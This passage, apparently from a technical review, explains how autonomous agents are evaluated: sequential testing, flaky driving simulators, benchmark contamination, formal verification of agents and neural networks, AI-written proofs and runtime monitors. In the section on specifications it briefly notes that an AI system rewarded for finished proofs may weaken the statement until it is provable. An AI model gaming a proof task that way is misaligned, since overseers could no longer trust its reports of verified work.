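The tester can often reach a verdict sooner by checking the results after each run, but doing this with an ordinary significance test makes false alarms more likely. If the tester checks ten times at regular intervals and stops at the first significant difference, the risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. *Sequential tests* use stricter limits to allow for repeated checking. AgentAssay uses a classic one, Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*.

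Suppose the old version passes 90% of its runs, and the tester wants to know if the new one has fallen to 80%. The test keeps a running total of how much the results favour 80% over 90%:

- Each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.69, because failures are twice as likely at 80%.
- Each pass subtracts ln(0.9/0.8) ≈ 0.12.
- If the total reaches ln(0.90/0.05) ≈ 2.89, the version fails.
- If the total falls to ln(0.10/0.95) ≈ −2.25, the version passes.

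These limits give about a 5% risk of failing a version that still passes 90% of its runs, and about a 10% risk of passing one that has fallen to 80%. Five failures in a row are enough to fail the version, and 20 passes in a row are enough to pass it. On average the test takes about 54 runs at either pass rate, while a fixed-length test with the same risks needs about 100. (Bhardwaj's worked example gives 34 runs for a version that has fallen to 80%, but the formula in the same report gives about 54.) A version that passes about 85% of its runs takes about 80 runs to judge on average.

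The savings matter because running language-model agents can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that running each of 50 scenarios 100 times, at $5 to $15 a run, would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per check. The report's own experiments used much simpler tasks, and 7,605 runs with five language models cost only $227.

In those experiments, the sequential test needed 22 runs where the fixed test used 100. But every run passed, so the sequential test always stopped at the same early point, and the result doesn't show how it performs on a version that has got worse. AgentAssay also compares *behavioural fingerprints*, lists of numbers that describe a trace, such as how often the agent used each tool and how many steps it took. This method detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while pass/fail tests detected none because the pass rate never fell. However, a change in behaviour may be harmless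 or even an improvement. Bhardwaj plans further experiments with deliberately introduced regressions.

The report's largest claimed saving, 100%, comes from analysing old traces instead of running the agent. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this can't show whether a new version is worse, because a new version has no traces until it is run.

Wald's test in the example assumes that the tester knows which two pass rates to tell apart, but in practice the old version's rate is uncertain too. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents STEP, a sequential test for comparing two robot control programs whose success rates are both unknown. STEP pairs their results and keeps the risk of a false conclusion below a level that the tester chooses. It needs fewer runs when the difference is large, and the total is close to the smallest possible. STEP assumes that the new program is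 no better than the old one unless the results give strong evidence that it is, which suits a developer who will switch only for a real improvement. To look for a regression, the tester can swap the two programs and test whether the old one is better.

### Flaky simulators

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails even though neither the agent nor the scenario has changed. Language-model agents often behave differently from run to run because they choose their words partly at random. A driving agent may behave predictably and still get different results because the simulator doesn't run exactly the same way each time.

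Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2026), in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured this in two widely used simulators. In CARLA, which has detailed cities, traffic and pedestrians, they ran a standard set of 220 scenarios ten times each. Each scenario is a route of about 150 m with one dangerous event, such as a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, they ran 1,000 randomly generated scenarios ten times each.

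In CARLA, 96 of the 220 scenarios (43.6%) were flaky, compared with 3 of the 1,000 in MetaDrive. Osikowicz and colleagues called a scenario flaky if the number of violations of any rule varied between runs. A scenario in which the car hit one vehicle in some runs and two in others counted as flaky, even though the car failed every time, so the share of scenarios that switched between passing and failing may be lower than 43.6%. The two simulators also ran different driving agents on different roads, and MetaDrive had no pedestrians, so the gap doesn't come from the simulators alone.

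Ten runs can also miss flakiness, because a test that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing all ten.

To find the cause, Osikowicz and colleagues compared traces of the same scenario and looked for the first difference. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, it appeared within the first three observations, which suggests that the differences start while the simulator is setting up the scene. Small differences then grow, and in CARLA the average similarity between traces fell below 10% after 12 seconds, where 100% means identical. In MetaDrive it was still 95.4% after two minutes.

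In one CARLA scenario, a small difference in another vehicle's position changes the outcome. The vehicle cuts in from the lane to the right of the tested car. In one run, it has already pulled ahead of the tested car when it cuts in, and the crash is so severe that the tested car can't continue. In another, it is still slightly behind, and the tested car recovers from a milder collision and finishes the route.

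The variation was mostly in the rules on avoiding collisions with other vehicles and keeping up with surrounding traffic. Both depend on the exact movements of simulated vehicles. A known bug in CARLA's collision detection may also have contributed. Results for most other rules, including the one on avoiding collisions with pedestrians, hardly varied. A tester can therefore have more confidence in a single CARLA run at the pedestrian crossing than in one on a busy motorway.

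### Why the same run comes out differently

CARLA uses a *game engine*, software that calculates how objects move and draws the resulting scene. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, explain that game engines prioritise smooth, fast graphics over exact repetition. Some engines advance the simulated clock by the time it took to draw the last picture, so a busy computer divides the same simulated second into different steps. Engines also divide work between processors, which may finish in a different order each time. The same calculations in the same order give the same answer, but changing the order can change the answer slightly because computers round their results.

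Chance and colleagues ran simple scenarios in an older version of CARLA, with vehicles and pedestrians following fixed routes, and repeated each 1,000 times. They fixed the time step and varied how busy the computer was. This table gives the largest standard deviation in anyone's position:

| Scenario | All runs | Computer at most 75% busy, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
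| Two vehicles collide | 31 cm | 1 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian | 59 cm | practically 0 |
| Pedestrians only | practically 0 | practically 0 |

If a car normally stops half a metre from a pedestrian, a variation of 59 cm could decide whether it hits her. Chance and colleagues consider a variation of up to 1 cm acceptable for this kind of test. CARLA stayed within that limit when the computer was at most 75% busy and the run ended at the first collision. Running many simulations at once on the same computer to save time may therefore make the results less reliable.

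Rare deviations are easy to miss. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical, while the other three differed by more than about 10 cm. A tester who made only 100 runs would have had a 74% chance of seeing no deviation.

### What to do with a flaky test

Deleting flaky tests can remove evidence of real faults, because a car that hits a bicycle in three runs out of ten has a problem. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, watched videos of 40 flaky tests. Only one showed something physically impossible, in which the streets disappeared and the car was no longer on the ground. In 11, vehicles became unstable, for instance when the tested car began turning round on the spot. The other 28 showed plausible driving, with outcomes that differed between runs.

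The same study tested five combinations of simulator and driving agent, running each scenario ten times. The share of tests that switched between passing and failing on the worst-affected rule ranged from 1% to 74% across the combinations. The lowest figure came from a car that only had to keep to its lane on an empty road. Three of the combinations used CARLA with different driving agents, and their figures were 6%, 16% and 40%, so flakiness depends on the agent as well as the simulator.

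Flakiness also affects automated searches for failures. Amini and colleagues tried 1,000 random scenarios and counted how many produced a failure. With one driving agent, running each scenario once revealed 19 failures to keep a safe distance from other vehicles, while running each ten times revealed 66. The count of failures therefore depends heavily on how often the tester repeats each scenario, so two search tools are comparable only if their testers repeat scenarios equally often. The result doesn't prove that repeating scenarios is better than trying new ones, because the second search used ten times as many runs.

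Amini and colleagues trained programs to predict from a single run whether a test is flaky, so that the tester can repeat only the tests that the program flags. On three of the combinations, these programs achieved F1 scores of 82%, 85% and 96%. An F1 score combines the share of flaky tests found with the share of flags that are correct.

Osikowicz and colleagues recommend measuring flakiness before starting a test campaign, by running at least 30 scenarios ten times each. At five minutes a run, this takes 25 hours. Testers should then repeat every test if they have time, and compare the versions statistically. Ten repeats are often too few for this comparison. If the old version fails a test in three runs out of ten and the new one in six, a difference at least that large would occur about 37% of the time even if both versions were equally likely to fail.

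### Shrinking a failing scenario

A shorter test can be less flaky. *Delta debugging* shortens a failing test to the parts needed to reproduce the failure. It splits the scenario into pieces, removes some of them and reruns the rest. If the shorter scenario still fails, it continues with that one. Otherwise it tries removing other or smaller pieces. It stops when removing any single remaining piece would make the failure disappear.

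Flakiness breaks this method, because a shortened scenario may pass by chance and make the removed piece look essential when it is irrelevant. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) therefore rerun the original scenario several times and group its failures by type. They then check statistically whether a shortened scenario produces the same type of failure. Repeating every shortened scenario would take too long, so their faster version runs each one once and repeats only the promising ones.

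Some tests of the method used software that decides which lift answers each call, with full-day records of 3,105 to 6,558 passengers in two real buildings. Others used a small simulated rover following tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. The lift software makes some random choices, while the rover's results vary mainly because of the simulator and the timing of messages between its programs.

The shortened scenarios reproduced the failure more often than the originals. With the faster method, the typical reproduction rate was 100% on two of the rover's three circuits and over 80% on the third. Valle and colleagues suggest that each extra step gives random differences another chance to change the outcome. Some of the improvement comes from selection, since the method keeps only shortened scenarios that reproduce the failure. The study also covered only two systems, so it is unclear how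 widely the result applies. Still, a test that fails nearly every time is useful in a regression suite, because a few passes are then good evidence that the developer has fixed the fault.

### How a suite wears out

A suite becomes less informative as developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions that all have a true pass rate of 90%, runs each one 200 times and keeps the one with the highest score. That score will be about 94% on average, but the chosen version would average about 90% on fresh scenarios. Developers can guard against this by reserving some scenarios to run only before a release.

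SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks for AI agents, became less useful for other reasons. Each task comes from a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent has to change the project's code, and automated tests check whether the change works. Although it is a public benchmark rather than one team's regression suite, companies also used it to compare new models with old ones. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

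One reason was that the problems and their solutions were public, so they could end up in models' training data. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each reproduce some of the original solutions from memory. A newer model might therefore score higher because it remembers more answers.

Another reason was a faulty oracle. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. This percentage applies only to the audited tasks, though The Decoder applies it to the whole benchmark. The audit establishes faults in about 16% of the full set (0.276 × 0.594), so an agent that wrote correct code without knowing what the tests expected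 might struggle to score much above 84%. The best score was already 80.9%, which left little room to measure real progress.

The tests also accepted work that they should have rejected. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review changes that had passed the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). The three projects account for only 95 of the 500 tasks, so the share of rejected changes might differ in the other projects.

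A private suite for a driving agent is less likely to leak, but its oracles can go out of date. If the car's new specification requires it to slow to 30 km/h whenever someone stands near the kerb, the improved version will fail an old test that requires it to keep up with traffic. Developers then have to correct the test and rerun the old version on the corrected suite to keep the comparison fair.

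### What a clean result means

A clean result means the tester detected no loss on the scenarios in the suite. How reassuring this is depends on the number of runs. Suppose the old version passes 95 runs out of 100 and the new one passes 92. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the change ranges from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 4. A developer who can't accept a loss of 5 points needs more runs before releasing the new version.

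Running the same suite more times can't show that a new version is worse in situations the suite leaves out. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* describes a method that instead searches for scenarios in which two versions behave differently. It uses rules about how behaviour should change when the scenario changes, for example that a car should not approach a crossing faster after it starts to rain. The search varies both the scenario and the change to find combinations in which one version breaks the rule more than the other. Practitioners who gave early feedback for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of tests for driving systems, thought the method could support regression testing.

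The developer can add any new failures from such a search to the suite. Until then, a clean result says nothing about them.

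## What can formal verification prove about an agent?

Formal verification can cover situations that nobody has tested, by proving that a model of the agent meets its specification in every case the model allows. The model is a simplified description of the agent and its surroundings, with explicit limits on what can happen.

At the crossing, the proof needs only three limits: the car travels at 50 km/h or less, starts to brake within 0.5 s, and then brakes at 6 m/s² or more. Its stopping distance grows with speed and reaction time and shrinks with harder braking, so the longest stop combines the highest speed, the slowest reaction and the weakest braking. That distance is just under 23.1 m, as before, so the car stops in time for any pedestrian who steps out at least that far ahead. This one calculation covers the infinitely many combinations of speed, reaction time and braking within those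 limits.

The wet road, where the car brakes at only 4 m/s² and needs about 31 m to stop, lies outside this model, so the proof no longer applies. The developer can instead prove a new result for a lower speed. At speed *v*, the car covers 0.5*v* while reacting and *v*²/8 while braking. These distances add up to 23.1 m at about 11.7 m/s, so a car that stays below 42 km/h in the wet can again stop within 23.1 m. To apply this limit, the car needs a way to tell when the road is wet.

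Few agents reduce to one formula, so engineers use programs to find or check the proofs. The best program depends mostly on whether the agent follows written rules or uses a neural network to make decisions.

### Checking every choice of a rule-based agent

The team testing the BERT2 robot used a model checker to generate tests, but model checkers are mainly meant to confirm that a requirement holds on every path through a model, or to return a path that breaks it.

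In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster apply model checking to agents whose decisions are programmed as beliefs, goals and plans. A *belief* is a stored statement about the world, which may be false. A *goal* is something the agent should bring about, and a *plan* is a rule that links goals and beliefs to actions. In their example, an agent has the goal of eating and believes that it has money but no food, so it goes to the shop, buys food, goes home and eats.

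Many autonomous systems keep such a decision-maker separate from the software that handles continuous control. An autopilot can fly an aircraft to a chosen destination, and the decision-maker acts only if the destination changes or something goes wrong. This separation makes it feasible to check the decision-maker exhaustively. The distance to a pedestrian can take infinitely many values, but the decision-maker may receive only a yes or no answer to "is a pedestrian on the crossing?".

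The check goes like this:

1. An engineer works out from the agent's program which perceptions it can receive.
2. The model checker, AJPF, executes the program. Wherever a perception might or might not arrive, it explores both possibilities.
3. On every branch, it compares the agent's beliefs, goals and actions with a requirement in temporal logic.
4. If a branch breaks the requirement, AJPF returns it as a counterexample.

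Suppose the car at the crossing has one plan that brakes for a pedestrian and another that keeps speed when a vehicle follows too closely. The requirement is

□ (B *pedestrian on crossing* ⇒ A *brake*)

where B means "the agent believes" and A means "the agent performs the action". Two yes-or-no perceptions give four combinations. In one of them both plans apply, and if the program gives priority to the plan about the following vehicle, the car drives on towards the pedestrian. Anyone could find this by hand. With 20 perceptions there are over a million combinations at every decision, and their order can matter too.

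Fisher and colleagues found a subtler fault of this kind in a satellite's control program. They were trying to prove that the satellite would always return to its path after a malfunction knocked it off. The proof failed because a request to move elsewhere could arrive during the recovery, and the satellite would then try to go to two places at once.

### Right choices from wrong beliefs

A proof of this kind is about the agent's choices. Fisher and colleagues describe a rescue robot that searches for earthquake survivors. They proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it also believes that it has found someone or that the area is empty. The proof still holds if the robot leaves a survivor behind because its sensors missed her under the rubble.

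There are two arguments for proving that an agent never chooses an option it believes to be dangerous, rather than proving that its actions are safe. First, nobody has an exact model of the real world, so nobody can prove what an action will lead to. Second, people judge each other in a similar way, since a driver who uses the available information competently counts as a safe driver even if something unforeseeable happens. The proof also helps after an accident, because it rules out the explanation that the agent chose an option it believed to be dangerous.

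The second argument is more useful for assigning blame than for preventing harm. If a car on a wet road mistakes a pedestrian 30 m away for a reflection, it believes the crossing is clear, keeps its speed and hits her, yet still satisfies the requirement above. The proof leaves out perception, which is much of the difficulty of driving.

Cardoso, Ferrando and colleagues (2021), in *Agents and Robots for Reliable Engineered Autonomy*, point out that sensors can deliver data faster than this kind of agent can reason about it. Engineers therefore add filters, often designed for a single application. Even if the sensors work well, a filter that discards a brief glimpse of the pedestrian would leave the car with a false belief, and AJPF would detect no fault in the car's plans.

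An engineer can get a stronger conclusion by adding assumptions. If the rescue robot's sensors detect every survivor and its motors work properly, it leaves only when it has found someone or the area really is empty. Each assumption needs its own evidence, such as sensor tests. The same approach works for teams. Fisher and colleagues check a searching robot and a rubble-lifting robot separately, then combine the results with an assumption that messages between the robots arrive.

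Turning a rule into logic can expose problems in the rule. In another of their examples, an uncrewed aircraft has to follow the British Rules of the Air. One rule requires an aircraft that meets another head-on to turn right. Another requires it to make all turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise. The two rules conflict when aircraft meet head-on near an aerodrome. The formula for the left-turn rule avoids the conflict by covering only turns made for navigation. That is a sensible reading, but the engineers had to supply it.

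AJPF checks the agent's source code. Other tools, such as MCMAS, check an abstract model that an engineer has to build first and may get wrong. But MCMAS can check strategic properties, such as whether a group of agents can force an outcome whatever the others do. Cardoso and colleagues also describe proofs about platoons, which are lines of vehicles that drive close together. One team checked that a model of a platoon keeps its safety properties while vehicles join and leave, then ran some of the modelled behaviour in a simulator.

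### Pushing a set of situations through a network

Many agents use only a neural network to turn measurements into commands, so they have no written plans to check. *Reachability analysis* takes a set of possible measurements and calculates a set that contains every command the network could produce from them.

Here is a very small network for the crossing. Its input is the distance *g* to the pedestrian, and its output is a braking command in m/s²:

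- *h*₁ = max(0, *g* − 10)
- *h*₂ = max(0, *g* − 14)
- braking = 2 + *h*₁ − *h*₂

Units like *h*₁ and *h*₂, which replace negative numbers with zero, are called ReLUs and are very common in neural networks. For every distance from 20 to 30 m, *h*₁ is 4 more than *h*₂, so the network commands 6 m/s².

The simplest method tracks a separate range for each quantity. Here *h*₁ lies between 10 and 20, and *h*₂ between 6 and 16. If the tool treats these ranges as independent, the lowest command is 2 + 10 − 16 = −4, which means speeding up, and the highest is 2 + 20 − 6 = 16. This range is an *over-approximation* because it contains every command the network can give and many that it never gives. If the specification requires at least 5 m/s², the tool can't prove that the network meets it and raises a false alarm.

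Verification tools commonly tighten the range in two ways. The tool can split the input into pieces. For distances from 20 to 21 m, the same calculation gives commands between 5 and 7 m/s², and the other nine one-metre pieces give the same result, so the proof succeeds. The tool can also replace the box with a shape that records which quantities rise and fall together. A *zonotope*, for example, retains the fact that *h*₁ and *h*₂ both grow with *g*.

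Splitting the inputs works only when there are few of them. Dividing each of five inputs into ten pieces makes 100,000 cases, and a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture has 3,072 inputs. For larger networks, tools often split on the ReLUs instead, handling the case where a unit outputs zero separately from the case where it doesn't.

### Closing the loop

In a closed loop, the tool has to propagate the set through the network and then through the equations of motion, and repeat both steps for each decision.

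This creates another kind of false alarm. Suppose a different network commands 4 m/s² when the pedestrian is 30 m away and brakes harder at shorter distances, up to 8 m/s² at 20 m and below. The car is travelling at 13.9 m/s, somewhere between 20 and 30 m from her. It stops in about 12 m from 20 m away and in no more than about 24 m from 30 m away, and it also stops in time from every distance in between. But a tool that stores only the two ranges, 20 to 30 m and 4 to 8 m/s², must also consider a car that is 20 m away and brakes at 4 m/s². That car would hit her, so the tool reports a possible collision, even though the network always commands 8 m/s² at 20 m.

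The errors also build up, because whatever the tool adds to the set at one step becomes part of the input at the next. Over a long run, the set can grow until it includes a collision almost regardless of how well the car drives.

If the over-approximated set contains no collision, neither does the real one, as long as the model is right and the tool has no bugs. A collision in the over-approximated set may be a false alarm, so the tester has to refine the calculation or look for a real run that ends in a collision.

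### From ACAS Xu to the competitions

The best-known early test of these methods used ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a table of about 2 GB, and researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table, which took up only a few megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and selects one of five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. Testing alone is unconvincing because a network can match the table at nearly every entry and still give bad advice between entries.

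Each network has 300 ReLUs. If every unit can be either zero or active, there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, patterns to consider. In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that postpones choosing between zero and active for each unit and often avoids the choice entirely. Reluplex proved, for instance, that most of the networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. It also found inputs for which networks violated other requirements. Some proofs took more than a day each.

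Each of these proofs covered a single piece of advice. Proving that the network never advises "clear of conflict" in some situation doesn't show that two aircraft will stay apart over the next minute, because that also depends on how the aircraft move and on later advice.

ACAS Xu has since become a standard benchmark and was still in use at the 2025 competition described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The organisers evaluated seven tools on up to 25 benchmarks. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits in a benchmark may total at most six hours.

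A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a real counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer, so guessing gains points on average only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. The organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if the tool supplies an input that breaks the property. A false proof could therefore go unnoticed if no tool finds such an input.

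The winner, α,β-CROWN, bounds each network's output with linear functions and splits the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. NNV, which placed fifth, first searches for a counterexample in simulation. If it finds none, it tries a coarse over-approximation, then a finer one, and finally an exact calculation where possible. For larger networks, NNV also offers a statistical method, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

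VNN-COMP asks about single responses. A separate yearly competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for neural networks in closed loops. The table compares typical problems from both:

| Problem | Size of network | Inputs | What a proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 units | 5 | One decision, over wide ranges of position and speed |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million parameters | About 150,000 | One decision, for small changes to one picture |
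| Adaptive cruise control | 100 units | 5 | 50 decisions in 5 s |
| Quadcopter | 192 units | 12 | 50 decisions in 5 s |

These are the problems the organisers set, and a tool may enter a benchmark without solving all of it. Tools can attempt a network with millions of parameters when the question concerns one picture and its near neighbours, but the networks are tiny when it concerns everything that might happen over several seconds. The car's stop at the crossing takes 2.8 s and would fit within the closed-loop limits, but an hour's drive at ten decisions a second involves 36,000 decisions.

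### Calculating the chance of failure

The methods so far show whether a failure can happen, and for many agents it is bound to be possible, because any sensor can fail. *Probabilistic model checking* calculates how likely the failure is. Fisher and colleagues call this the most important extension of their method, because it would let them check whether an agent ever takes an option it believes is more likely to end badly than the alternatives.

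The model lists the possible states and the probability of moving from each state to each other state. Let *p*(*s*) be the chance of eventually reaching a collision from state *s*. It is 1 for a collision and 0 once the car has stopped safely. For every other state,

*p*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*s*, *s*′) × *p*(*s*′)

where *P*(*s*, *s*′) is the probability of moving from *s* to *s*′, and the sum runs over all the states that can come next. A computer solves these equations together.

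Suppose the pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead and the car's detector looks for her every 0.1 s. The car must detect her before the distance falls below 23.1 m, which allows five looks. The detector misses her on the first look with probability 0.1. After a miss, the next look misses with probability 0.8, because whatever hid her is probably still there. Working backwards from the last look:

| Looks missed so far | Chance of missing all the rest |
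|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.512 |
| 1 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.041 |

The car detects her too late in about 4% of such cases. Unlike an estimate from simulated runs, this figure has no sampling error, but it depends entirely on the probabilities in the model. If the engineer had assumed that the car misses her with probability 0.1 on each look, independently of the other looks, the answer would have been 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The first model's figure is about 4,000 times higher, even though both models use the same probability of missing her on the first look.

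When nobody knows a probability, such as how often a pedestrian hesitates halfway across the road, the engineer can leave the pedestrian's choice open. The tool then calculates the highest chance of failure over everything the pedestrian might do. This is safer than guessing the probability, but the result may describe a pedestrian who always does the worst possible thing.

Large models are also a problem for every kind of model checker. Each extra yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so 10 facts can give about 1,000 states and 30 can give over a billion. Engineers therefore leave out details, and each omission adds an assumption about the real system.

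### How AI has cut the labour of proof

The main obstacle to formally verifying ordinary software used to be human effort. A standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes it as about 8,700 lines of code with a proof that it does exactly what its specification requires for every input. That proof took about 20 person-years.

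Language models can now write such proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, programs that run them on many generated inputs and check for crashes. Claude turned the expected result of each test into a mathematical statement about the compiled program and wrote a proof. A separate program, the proof checker Rocq, checked every step, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning.

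EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 fuzz tests. They show that each program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, for any of the more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs under 64 MB. The work took a few weeks.

Some of the bugs Claude found along the way show why proof can succeed where testing fails. One, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"). A fuzz test that tries mostly small files would be very unlikely to trigger it.

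The comparison with seL4 isn't quite fair, because "doesn't crash" is a much weaker property than "does exactly what it should". A decoder that turns every photograph black could still be proved not to crash. A later project at Google DeepMind comes closer to seL4's standard. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents proved that the messaging app Signal's compiled encryption code matches its specification. The agents wrote over 1.2 million lines of proof code for the mathematics of the protocol and 5.3 million to connect it to the compiled program. They flagged about 1% of the code for people to review.

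Theorem's *lf-lean* estimates how much human time AI saved on another task. AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to another proof language, Lean, and proved the translation correct. People spent about two days on it, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. The estimate comes from a company that works on AI verification, and a textbook is tidier than most software, but even a tenth of that saving would be large.

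Several companies now want to do this for software in general. Clark Barrett, who helped create Reluplex, is co-chief executive of one of them, &Truth. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that somebody must still write down how an application should behave before an AI system can verify it, and that designers can't foresee everything that will happen once people use it.

### Why proofs about code don't settle what a learned policy will do

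A driving agent's neural network is a long list of numbers, which a fairly short program multiplies and adds. Claude could probably prove that this program never crashes, or even that it does the arithmetic exactly as specified. The car might still mistake a pedestrian for a reflection, because that mistake is in the numbers and a correct program would reproduce it every time.

A proof about a neural network requires a specification of what the network should do, and nobody has a good one for perception. Claude could take a ready-made requirement from the crash tests, but there is no comparable formula for "this picture contains a pedestrian". Engineers train networks to recognise such pictures because they can't define them. The image proofs at VNN-COMP avoid the problem by starting from a picture with a known label and proving that small changes to it don't alter the network's answer. They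 don't cover pictures that differ more than slightly from the labelled ones.

Verifying a closed-loop system that includes a camera is harder still. The cruise-control benchmark has equations for distance and speed, but a car that steers by camera would also need an equation for the camera image from every position, in every light, and with pedestrians in any clothing.

Size makes language-model agents even harder to verify. A model with 200 billion parameters is more than a thousand times larger than VGG-16. The requirement "never mislead the customer" is also no easier to formalise than "contains a pedestrian". More capable AI may find proofs about larger networks, but someone would still have to decide what to prove.

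Engineers can partly avoid this problem by proving properties of the code that surrounds the learned part. Suppose a customer-service agent can pay refunds only through a small program that rejects any payment above €100. A proof that the program always does this covers every message the language model could write, so no customer can persuade the agent to make a larger single payment. The agent may still refund €90 to someone who should get nothing.

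### Specification, model and implementation

A correct proof may not apply to the real agent, because the requirement or the description of the agent may be wrong, or the program may behave differently from its description. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, think these problems are now the bottleneck because proofs have become easy to produce.

The *specification* can be wrong in ways that are hard to spot. In one example from a benchmark called FaithformBench, an AI system had to translate a deliberately false piece of school algebra into a formal statement. The algebra claimed that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system translated it but declared *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false statement became provable. A proof that the car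 is safe whenever it brakes at 60 m/s² or more would have the same defect, since no road car can brake that hard.

In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, Lean accepted 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics, but only 60.5% of the agent's translations meant the same as the original. In another, language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty software specifications. An AI system rewarded for finished proofs also has an incentive to weaken the statement until it can prove it. A person therefore has to read the specification, even if nobody reads the proof.

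The *model* can differ from the agent's surroundings, as it does when the road is wet, or from the agent itself, including its code. A research team asked Claude to write a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database, and Claude essentially wrote the textbook version of the method Etcd uses. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd itself. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real code.

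The *implementation* includes everything that has to work as expected when the program runs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzz tests on a verified version of zlib, a program for compressing data. The tests exposed a buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The fault was in Lean's runtime, the software that the verified program needs to run. The proof depended on the assumption that this software worked correctly.

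Rounding also causes trouble, because proofs often use exact numbers while computers use rounded ones. At VNN-COMP, some tools reported outputs for their counterexamples that differed from what the organisers' reference software calculated for the same network and input. The organisers ignored the tools' figures and recalculated every output. Rounding could similarly put a car on the wrong side of the exact distance at which its network switches from driving on to braking.

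Proving properties of compiled code, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind did, removes the risk that a faulty compiler will invalidate the result. The proofs still depend on a description of how the processor and operating system behave.

Tolmach and Klaus recommend running the model and the real program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results, which catches some mismatches with little effort. At the crossing, if the formula predicts a stop within 23.1 m and the simulated car takes 25 m, either the model or the car needs correcting. On the road, a runtime monitor can compare the car's measured braking with the 6 m/s² assumed in the proof.

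## What can monitors check while the agent is running?

A program that compares the car's braking with the figure assumed in a proof is doing *runtime verification*, which means checking one execution of a system against a precise rule. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart describe the usual arrangement in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. An engineer writes the rule in temporal logic, and a program translates it into a monitor, which reads the events of a run one at a time, live or from a recorded trace.

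A monitor doesn't need a description of how the agent works, so it can check a language model that is far too large to verify by proof. But its verdict covers only the run it checked, while a proof covers every case in the formal model it is based on. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes the same tradeoff for robots, where monitoring can handle more complicated systems but gives weaker guarantees.

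### Satisfied, violated or undecided

A monitor often has to judge a run that isn't over. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts:

- *Violated*: no possible continuation of the run would satisfy the rule.
- *Satisfied*: every possible continuation would satisfy it.
- *Undecided*: some continuations would satisfy it and others wouldn't.

In the run where the pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead of the car, she walks at 1.4 m/s, so she needs 5 s to cross if the road is 7 m wide. One monitor checks □ (*d* > 0), the rule that the gap *d* must always stay above zero. Another checks that the car stays off the crossing until she has reached the far kerb.

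| Time (s) | Event | Gap always above zero | Stay off until she has crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | She steps out | Undecided | Undecided |
| 0.5 | The car starts to brake | Undecided | Undecided |
| 2.8 | The car stops 7 m short | Undecided | Undecided |
| 5.0 | She reaches the far kerb | Undecided | Satisfied |
| 9.0 | The car drives over the crossing | Undecided | Satisfied |

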